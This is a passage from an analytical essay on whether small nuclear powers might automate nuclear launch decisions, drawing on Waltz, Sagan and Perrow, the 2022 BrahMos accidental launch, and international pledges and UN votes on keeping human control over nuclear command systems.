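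Waltz thought a small state could meet these requirements easily. It might hide ten real weapons among ten dummies, and an attacker would hold back unless he was sure of destroying all the real ones. In the earlier model, the rival gained 50 from attacking and lost 100 if the victim retaliated. Waltz would put the loss much higher. If it were 1,000, any chance of retaliation above 5% would deter the rival, so the weak state, with its 30% chance of retaliating, would be safe without automation. His theory implies that weak states hardly need a dead hand, but their leaders may not find a 30% chance reassuring. India and Pakistan seemed content with untested, unassembled bombs in the early 1990s, yet both have since built larger forces and made them more ready to launch.

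Waltz also wrote that new nuclear states have "every incentive" to look after their weapons, and that any state able to build them must have skilled engineers. By extension, such a state would test an automated launch system thoroughly or refuse to install it. The Soviet high command rejected an automatic trigger, which fits this argument. But engineers who can build a bomb may not be able to write reliable warning software, which nobody can test against a real attack.

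A more serious difficulty is that, in Waltz's view, nuclear peace depends on rulers' fear, their "aversion to running catastrophic risks". A ruler may feel that fear when he approves an automated launch system, but the system would respond to an alarm without it, so the designers would have to build all the necessary caution into the launch conditions beforehand.

Jordan Seng argued in a 1997 article, *Less is More*, that a small force has fewer weapons, sites and people, so its leaders can supervise it directly and there are fewer places where something can go wrong. He added that they can protect it by hiding it, which reduces the need to delegate authority or keep missiles on high alert.

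The first part of Seng's argument applies well to automation. A system with ten components has 45 pairs that could affect each other in unplanned ways, few enough for engineers to check by hand. A system with 250 components, the estimated number of separate systems in the American arrangement, has 31,125 pairs.

### Sagan's case for accidents

Sagan draws on *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily understand. If the system is also tightly coupled, one step follows another quickly and with little slack. Automating a launch tightens the coupling by removing the pause in which an officer could telephone someone. A dead hand that waited an hour before acting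 would restore some of that slack.

Back-ups can make a system more complex, and even cause the accident they are supposed to prevent. The American bomber command worried that if the warning radar at Thule in Greenland went silent, nobody would know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications link had failed. NORAD installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion, and the bomber command also kept a B-52 circling overhead to watch the base. The B-52 carried nuclear weapons, and Sagan points out that if it had crashed and one had detonated, the explosion would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack. A B-52 on this mission did crash near the base in January 1968, though without a nuclear explosion. A small state that added sensors to its dead hand could create a similar risk.

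Organisations can also fail to learn from accidents. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a test tape. In 1979, a training tape caused the same kind of false alarm. Also during the Cuban crisis, officers in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them independently, and somebody altered the evidence before an investigation could reveal what they had done. Sagan explains that senior officials find it easier to blame an operator than to change a procedure, so operators avoid reporting mistakes. The engineers of an automated system would then never hear about some of its false readings.

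Sagan expects new nuclear states to have more accidents than the old ones did, because they are poorer, more secretive, closer to their enemies, more likely to pre-delegate launch authority and more prone to unrest. He illustrates the danger of pre-delegation with a case from Iraq. On 28 January 1991, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing an explosion so large that Soviet and Israeli officials saw it in satellite data and asked Washington about it. Iraqi officers were then under advance orders from Saddam to retaliate for a nuclear attack, and Sagan says that severed communications could have counted as evidence of one. The officers did not fire, but an automated system triggered by a flash detector and a dead telephone line might have.

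However, some of Sagan's evidence suggests that armed forces would resist automation. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay, a champion of crewed bombers, ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the US Air Force's priorities, behind four aircraft and a cruise missile. Officers who command missile units might object just as strongly to software that replaced them. But Sagan also argues that armed forces left to themselves prefer buying weapons to protecting them. That would keep the arsenal vulnerable, and this vulnerability tempts political leaders to automate.

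Peter Feaver's work adds a reason to worry about new nuclear states in particular. He expected their command systems to depend on how quickly the force must act and how far leaders trust their officers. Vulnerable missiles give a leader reason to let officers launch quickly, but a leader who fears a coup will be reluctant to give them that power. This conflict could also make automation attractive to a personalist ruler. *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015) notes that when Feaver wrote *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* in 1992, the most recent nuclear event was India's 1974 test. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, still found detailed analysis scarce.

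The two camps disagree less about small arsenals than their reputations suggest. Sagan wants the United States and Russia to become more like some new nuclear states, with very small forces, weapon components stored apart from the missiles, and civilians in charge of the warheads. He thinks the danger grows quickly once a state deploys assembled weapons. But an automated launch system needs assembled weapons with their codes in place, so a small state that automated its launches would give up much of what makes a small arsenal safe. A dead hand that only alerted a crew could leave the warheads in storage, but retaliation would be slower.

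### What changes with size

Arsenal size alone is a poor predictor of accidents. The National Interest's *Nuked*, an article arguing against very small arsenals, reports that the United States had five nuclear weapons accidents in 1950, when it had about 300 weapons, 20 in 1958, when it had about 7,300, and five in 1964, when it had about 29,000. These figures include only recorded accidents, but they suggest that what crews do with weapons matters more than how many there are. *Minimum Deterrence* (2014) also disputes that fewer weapons mean fewer accidents.

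A smaller arsenal makes command easier to automate safely in some ways and harder in others. Some of the effects in the table come from poverty, geography or politics, which often accompany a small arsenal but do not have to.

| Typical of a small nuclear power | Makes automation safer | Makes automation more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Few weapons | Fewer launchers to connect and inspect | Each test launch uses up a larger share of the missiles |
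| Few independent sensors | Fewer parts to maintain | No second sensor to expose a false alarm |
| Short warning time | No benefit | Less time to check an alarm, though this matters little to a dead hand that waits |
| Small testing budget | No benefit, though a simple system needs fewer tests | Warning software costs about as much to test for 20 missiles as for 2,000 |
| Secrecy | Enemies find it harder to jam or imitate the signals | Fewer engineers see the design and notice its faults |
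| Little outside criticism | No benefit | Nobody outside the programme can press for repairs |
| Large share of the force lost if retaliation is late | No benefit | Strong pressure to launch before confirming the attack |

Secrecy probably protects a system less than its owners think. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages through an undersea cable it considered safe, although a sign on the beach warned fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable, and Sagan says the Soviet Union kept using it until a spy revealed the operation. An enemy could similarly learn a dead hand's signals without the owner knowing.

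The share of the force at risk matters most for launch on warning. If a first strike destroys 90% of a force of 1,500 warheads, 150 are left and the leaders can wait. The same percentage loss from a force of 20 leaves two. Waltz would say that two are enough to deter an attack, but a frightened government may prefer to fire before the missiles land.

A small arsenal makes a dead hand simpler to build and inspect, but it makes automated launch on warning more dangerous because the state has worse warning data and more reason to act on it.

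### Pakistan's command system

India and Pakistan are an imperfect test of these claims. Each has somewhat under 200 warheads, which is small compared with Russia's arsenal but far more than the ten weapons in Waltz's example. Neither is publicly known to have an automated launch system.

Pakistan's National Command Authority, set up in 2000, decides on nuclear use. The prime minister chairs it, and its members include senior ministers and military chiefs. The Strategic Plans Division, a military-led secretariat, manages the arsenal from day to day. A constitutional amendment of November 2025 also created a commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the recommendation of its chief. The army therefore has much more influence than the prime minister's chairmanship suggests, and the civilian checks that Sagan considers essential are weak.

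Pakistani officials say that at least two people must take part in any step towards using a weapon, that warheads have code locks, and that the division screens its staff. Outsiders cannot inspect any of this. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Vipin Narang explains that a modern code lock allows only a limited number of tries and is hard to bypass, but can only delay unauthorised use. Pakistan's safety record also includes the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for years. The case did not involve launch authority, but it shows how much can go wrong in a secret programme with little outside scrutiny.

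The main dispute is about what happens in wartime. Pakistan has developed the Nasr, a missile with a range of roughly 60 to 70 kilometres, to stop an Indian armoured advance. It would have to be near the front, where Indian forces could overrun it or cut its communications. Pakistani officials insist that the National Command Authority would still have to authorise its use. Many outside analysts doubt that arrangement could work in battle and expect commanders to receive the codes, and perhaps the authority, before the fighting reaches them.

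Automating the launch of Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile would have little benefit. A sensor could detect an invasion, but the crew would still have to move the missile, hide it and choose a moment when Indian tanks are within range. A dead hand would suit Pakistan's longer-range missiles better, because their likely targets are cities and bases that planners can choose in advance.

### The BrahMos launch of March 2022

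On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said the missile first headed towards an Indian test range and then turned. It flew for just under seven minutes, nearly four of them in Pakistani airspace, and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It had no live warhead, and nobody died.

India said two days later that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused the launch. In August the air force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures. The air force later told a Delhi court that the missiles' combat connectors had been left plugged in when they should have been disconnected.

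Pakistan tracked the missile but did not fire back. It announced the incident the next day, summoned an Indian diplomat and demanded a joint investigation, which India did not agree to. It also asked why India had not warned it at once, since the two armies have a hotline. Press reports citing unnamed officials said that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to strike India but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong.

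A dead-hand system would not have reacted, because there was no nuclear explosion and nobody lost contact with Islamabad. The danger would have come from automated launch on warning. Radar could show a fast missile coming from India but not what it carried, and the system would have had about four minutes to react once the missile turned. It would have held fire if its rules required a large incoming salvo, but designers who feared that one missile could kill the leadership might have set it to respond to one.

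Pakistan's officers could avoid a disaster just by waiting for the missile to land, even without an explanation from India. Engineers could program a machine to do the same, but a state that fears decapitation would be reluctant to wait for the first missile to land. It also helped that the accident happened in peacetime. In May 2025, when India was deliberately firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases, neither officers nor software could easily have recognised an accidental one.

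Waltz's supporters can fairly claim that two nuclear-armed enemies handled the accident with restraint, though restraint was easier because the missile did little damage and the two countries were not in a crisis. Seng's supporters can add that the same mistake could not launch a nuclear warhead that a state stores apart from its missile. This protection is weakening because India now keeps some newer missiles in sealed canisters, probably with their warheads attached.

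In the BrahMos launch, trained officers skipped a safety step, the government was slow to warn its neighbour, and its official explanation changed from a technical fault to mistakes by three people. Sagan's supporters can cite all of this, but they cannot fairly call the launch one of Perrow's accidents, because leaving a connector plugged in is a simple error, not an unforeseen interaction. The missile was also conventional, and crews may handle nuclear weapons more carefully.

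Knopf warns that the theory with the better record of predictions may still be a bad basis for policy if the few cases it gets wrong are nuclear wars. For automated launch, the accident supports the pessimists more than the optimists. Automation would have removed the Pakistani officers who chose to wait, but India would still have needed technicians to maintain its missiles, and the mistake happened during maintenance.

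## What stronger powers can do to reduce the incentive

A stronger nuclear power can reduce a weaker one's incentive to automate nuclear command and launch decisions, though it cannot make that choice for it. It can make an attack seem less likely, help the weaker state stay able to retaliate under human control after one, prevent misunderstandings, or make automation politically damaging. These measures require different amounts of trust. A promise not to attack helps only if the weaker state believes it. But if that state's officers could retaliate reliably enough to deter an attack, automation would add little, whatever the state's leaders thought of the enemy's intentions.

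### Promises not to attack

The easiest measure is to promise not to attack the weaker state or kill its leaders. The United States gave North Korea a similar assurance in September 2005, when it said in a six-country joint statement that it had no intention of attacking or invading the North with nuclear or conventional weapons. North Korea tested its first nuclear device about a year later. In June 2018 President Trump promised Kim Jong Un security guarantees without saying what they would be. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said in August 2025 that his government respected the North's political system and would not try to absorb the North, but Kim's sister dismissed his overtures within days.

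Kim has good reasons to doubt such promises. A new American president can drop them, a U.S. promise may not bind South Korea, and the weapons that could kill him would remain in place.

The strikes of 2025 and 2026 gave him more reasons. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and Oman had been mediating between the two governments before the 2026 attack that killed Khamenei. In the 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran, the United States pledged not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, politically or militarily. That pledge is hard to reconcile with joining a war that began by killing Iran's supreme leader. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) quotes Laura Boldrini, an Italian member of parliament, who cited Venezuela and Iran among her examples of powerful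 states acting "without paying the price".

Verbal assurances have therefore lost much of their value, though they had little to begin with. Suppose Kim sees a 2% yearly chance of a decapitation strike. If he would once have given an American promise not to attack a 20% chance of holding, the promise would have cut his estimate to 1.6%. If he now gives it a 5% chance, his estimate falls only to 1.9%. His incentive to automate is nearly the same in both cases. Iran and Venezuela had no nuclear weapons, so their cases are weaker evidence about promises to a state that has them.

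### Limits on weapons and hacking

A stronger power can make its promise more believable by giving up some of the means to break it. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These included the Pershing IIs, which Soviet leaders had feared as decapitation weapons. Soviet inspectors could watch the Americans destroy them. The treaty ended in 2019.

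A similar treaty would achieve less today because finding targets depends increasingly on sensors and software. Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing who wrote that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile missile launchers. The United States could limit the number of missiles it keeps near China, but it could hardly prove that it had deleted a tracking program. A limit would also remove missiles it wants for a conventional war. South Korea has the same problem because missiles that can reach Kim's bunkers are also useful against other North Korean targets.

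States could also promise not to break into each other's nuclear command networks, though no nuclear rivals are publicly known to have made such a promise. A government that suspects hackers are in its network may expect its launch order to fail, and a cut communication link could help set off a dead hand. The stronger state would give up intelligence and perhaps a chance to stop a launch. It might prefer a narrower promise not to disrupt the networks, which would still allow spying. But spying and sabotage begin with the same kind of access, so a state that found an intruder would not know which was intended.

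India and Pakistan have a more modest arrangement, an agreement signed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of these installations every January and could add command centres to them. That addition would have been useful in May 2025, when India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. But Pakistan would have to tell India where those centres were, and India might have to avoid striking an important air base in wartime.

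### Making human-controlled retaliation more secure

A stronger power can also tolerate the forces that make its rival feel safe. In arms talks with the Soviet Union in the 1980s, the United States at first wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles. It dropped the demand in 1989, and the 1991 treaty allowed these missiles, with limits and inspections. The United States accepted that it might be unable to destroy them in a war, and in return the Soviet Union had less need to launch quickly.

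Tolerating North Korea's mobile missiles, or future missile submarines, would be much harder. The United Nations Security Council has demanded that North Korea abandon its ballistic missiles, so tolerating them would look like accepting North Korea as a nuclear power. Any missile that can survive an American attack can also be used to start a war. Kim also could not tell whether the United States had stopped hunting his launchers or had become better at hiding the hunt.

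Stronger powers could also make weaker powers' ability to retaliate more secure by limiting their own missile defences. Su and colleagues report that Pakistan has worked on missiles with several warheads partly because of India's improving defences. If India limited those defences, Pakistan would have less reason to enlarge its force, but India would be more exposed to China's missiles as well as Pakistan's.

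Sharing warning data could help a state that might otherwise launch on a false alarm. Around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat beside American ones in Colorado in case the date change caused old computers to produce false warnings. Later that year the two presidents agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Sharing has a military drawback, because the data reveal what the stronger state's satellites can and cannot detect. The weaker state also has good reason to distrust the data when it most needs to believe them, because a stronger state that was attacking would also report that no missiles were coming.

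Warning data would be easier to trust if they came from a partner. China could supply some to Pakistan or North Korea, and Su and colleagues mention reports that India was negotiating to buy long-range warning radars from Russia. But better warning can also give a state the option to launch on warning, so the data are most useful to a state that already has that option, as Russia does. For North Korea, protected command posts and spare radios would be safer, because they would help a human order get through without encouraging a faster one. The United States is very unlikely to supply them, but China could.

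### Hotlines, launch notices and an incidents agreement

Confidence-building measures can reduce misunderstandings without requiring either side to give up weapons. Horowitz describes them as Cold War tools for states that shared an interest in avoiding accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests.

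Hotlines and launch notifications are inexpensive, but they work only if somebody uses the channel and passes the message on. India had a hotline to Pakistan when it accidentally launched a BrahMos missile in March 2022, but it failed to warn Pakistan promptly. Norway notified Russia before launching a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the radar crew, and the launch caused a false alarm. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine calls in April 2023. Even if a call gets through, the other government may not believe it, since a country that had begun a surprise attack might also claim that the launch was a mistake. A call also cannot stop an automated launch system unless the person who answers can switch it off.

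Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between US and Soviet ships and aircraft. The proposed agreement would create a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. He suggests that the United States and China could build on their existing talks about maritime incidents.

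Suppose a software fault sends a South Korean drone towards Pyongyang. Under such an agreement, South Korea could immediately report that it had lost control, and North Korean officers could compare the report with earlier incidents. South Korea would have to admit to faults in its software, and the North might suspect that the report was a cover for testing its air defences. The agreement would make a malfunction less likely to start a crisis, but it would not reveal whether North Korea had automated its nuclear launches.

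### Who has promised human control

A public pledge could raise the political cost of automating, because a state caught breaking it would embarrass itself and its partners.

In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. They made the pledge in a working paper for the conference that reviews the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2024, the three states and Pakistan were among those that endorsed the Blueprint for Action of the REAIM summit, an international meeting on military AI. According to Su and colleagues, the blueprint includes a point on "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions.

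The November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons and did not expressly cover the actions that inform that decision. Horowitz writes that China, France, Britain and the United States have said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decision-making. That commitment goes further than a pledge to keep humans in control, which a leader could honor while relying heavily on a machine's advice.

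Horowitz also mentions an American-led Political Declaration on military AI, which sixty countries have endorsed. The first version, from February 2023, included a provision on human control of nuclear use, but the United States removed it before other countries endorsed the declaration in November.

In resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico proposed the text, which passed in committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto later argued that fast AI could leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis, though Karim reports that Fausto also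 thought it might identify threats more accurately.

The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

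| State | Position on human control of nuclear use | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Joint pledge in 2022 | Against |
| China | Joint understanding with the United States in 2024 | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the REAIM blueprint in 2024 | Abstained |
| India | Official statement at the UN in October 2026 | Abstained |
| Russia | No clear official position as of October 2025 | Against |
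| Israel | No known pledge | Against |
| North Korea | No known pledge, and a law that promises "automatic" retaliation | Against |

Speaking for India on 19 October 2026, after the vote, the member of parliament Manish Tewari clarified its position, saying that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026)). He also offered to turn India's policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal commitment. Such a commitment would do little to reassure Pakistan about its command centres, because India could still attack them with conventional missiles.

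Russia's position is less clear. Su and colleagues cite Western studies that found Russian experts broadly agree that humans should remain central to nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues, using a broader count, include Russia among seven states that have made some form of pledge.

A vote against the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is poor evidence that a state plans to automate. Britain, France and the United States had already promised human control. The resolution's opening lines call the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and its demand covers whole command systems, not just the decision to launch. Either point could have led a nuclear state with no wish to automate to vote against it.

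American opposition also extends beyond nuclear weapons. In 2025 the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. Only North Korea and Russia had opposed a similar text in committee a year earlier, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The American delegation warned that the 2025 resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

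Binding rules look unlikely for now. *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus. In November, countries negotiating over autonomous weapons agreed only to hold more talks within two years. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had agreed regulation was needed, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

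### Why outsiders cannot check the pledges

Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to verify that a launch system waits for an officer, because that may depend on a single setting. A state could demonstrate the safe setting and change it after the inspectors left. It would also be reluctant to show them the real system, for fear of sabotage.

States also disagree about what a pledge of human control means. Su and colleagues point out that some may take it to mean a human "in the loop", who must approve an action, and others a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can intervene. Under the second meaning, a state could keep its pledge while using a system that launches automatically unless an officer stops it within two minutes.

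Mennesson and Harjani explain that resolution 80/23 also calls for states to publish national policies. These would give other governments specific wording to question, though they would not prove anything about a state's equipment. They might also help an officer or engineer argue against automation in their own country.

### Pressure from China

China has more influence over North Korea than any other state that has endorsed human control of nuclear launches. It is the North's main trading partner, and a mistaken North Korean launch could bring nuclear war to China's border. China could privately ask Kim Jong Un to keep a person in every launch decision and offer him more secure communications in return. Kim would find the request easier to trust from China than from the United States, because he has less reason to suspect that China is preparing to attack him.

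China may not want to use its influence this way. Han argues that China views North Korea's arsenal as a useful counterweight to American influence in the region. If China pressed too hard, Kim could turn to Russia, his treaty ally. China might also ask the United States for something in return, such as fewer forces in the region. Even if Kim agreed, China would have as much trouble as anyone else checking that he had kept his word.

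### The case for keeping the threat

South Korea has no nuclear weapons of its own, so its government may reasonably see the ability to strike the North's missiles and leaders as its best protection. A strike might destroy some missiles before launch, and Kim may be less willing to start a war he expects to die in. Several of the measures above would weaken that protection.

In a July 2026 article for 38 North, Han calls for a stronger alliance between the United States and South Korea, and for "integrated nuclear sharing, technical innovation, and multi-layered diplomacy". He argues that North Korea's arsenal has changed from a means of survival into a tool for coercion and war, with long-range missiles meant to make the United States hesitate to intervene and shorter-range weapons meant to put pressure on South Korea. If he is right, a North Korean leader who felt safer from attack might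 threaten South Korea more.

South Korea faces a trade-off between limiting the damage of a nuclear war and making one less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten nuclear weapons would otherwise hit South Korea in a war, and that its strike plans would destroy six of them before launch. The plans would reduce the damage by 60%, but they might push Kim to automate or fire early. They lower the expected damage as long as they make nuclear war less than 2.5 times as likely. If the threat also deters Kim from starting a war, the expected damage falls further. Much of the dispute is about which of these effects is larger, and nobody has good data on either.

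There is some historical evidence for both sides. Pakistan's 1999 incursion into Kashmir came a year after its nuclear tests, which fits the fear that a safer arsenal emboldens its owner. But in 2010, when North Korea had only a few nuclear weapons, the vulnerability of its arsenal did not stop it from shelling a South Korean island and, according to an international investigation, sinking a South Korean warship.

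Han's proposals would also differ in how they affect Kim's incentive to automate. Under NATO's version of nuclear sharing, allied air forces train to deliver American bombs, which remain under American control until the president releases them. A similar arrangement could reassure South Koreans that the United States would retaliate on their behalf. Basing the nuclear-armed aircraft a few minutes from Pyongyang would greatly increase Kim's fear of a sudden decapitation strike, while basing them far away would add little to it. If technical innovation meant better missile defences, Kim would probably respond by building more missiles, not by automating.

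### Measures both camps could accept

People who want to maintain the threat to Kim and people who want to reduce his fear could both accept hotlines, launch notices and an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. None of these would require South Korea to give up any weapons. Both groups could also support a rule that limited raids avoid communications sites that might carry nuclear orders, because hitting one would bring little military benefit in a small clash and could start a nuclear war.

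They might also agree to state more clearly when South Korea would try to kill Kim. The threat deters him from using nuclear weapons only if he expects to be safer by holding back. South Korea's plan to punish a nuclear attack meets this condition, but a pre-emptive strike on his command posts would not. South Korea could keep all its missiles and say that it would target the leadership only after a nuclear attack. Kim would doubt this, because the same missiles could strike first, and South Korea would be giving up the option of stopping a launch by killing him.

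The two camps would probably still disagree about limiting the missiles that can reach Kim's bunkers. They would also disagree about letting China give him a more secure command network. Such a network could help keep the launch decision with his officers, but it would make his nuclear threats more credible.
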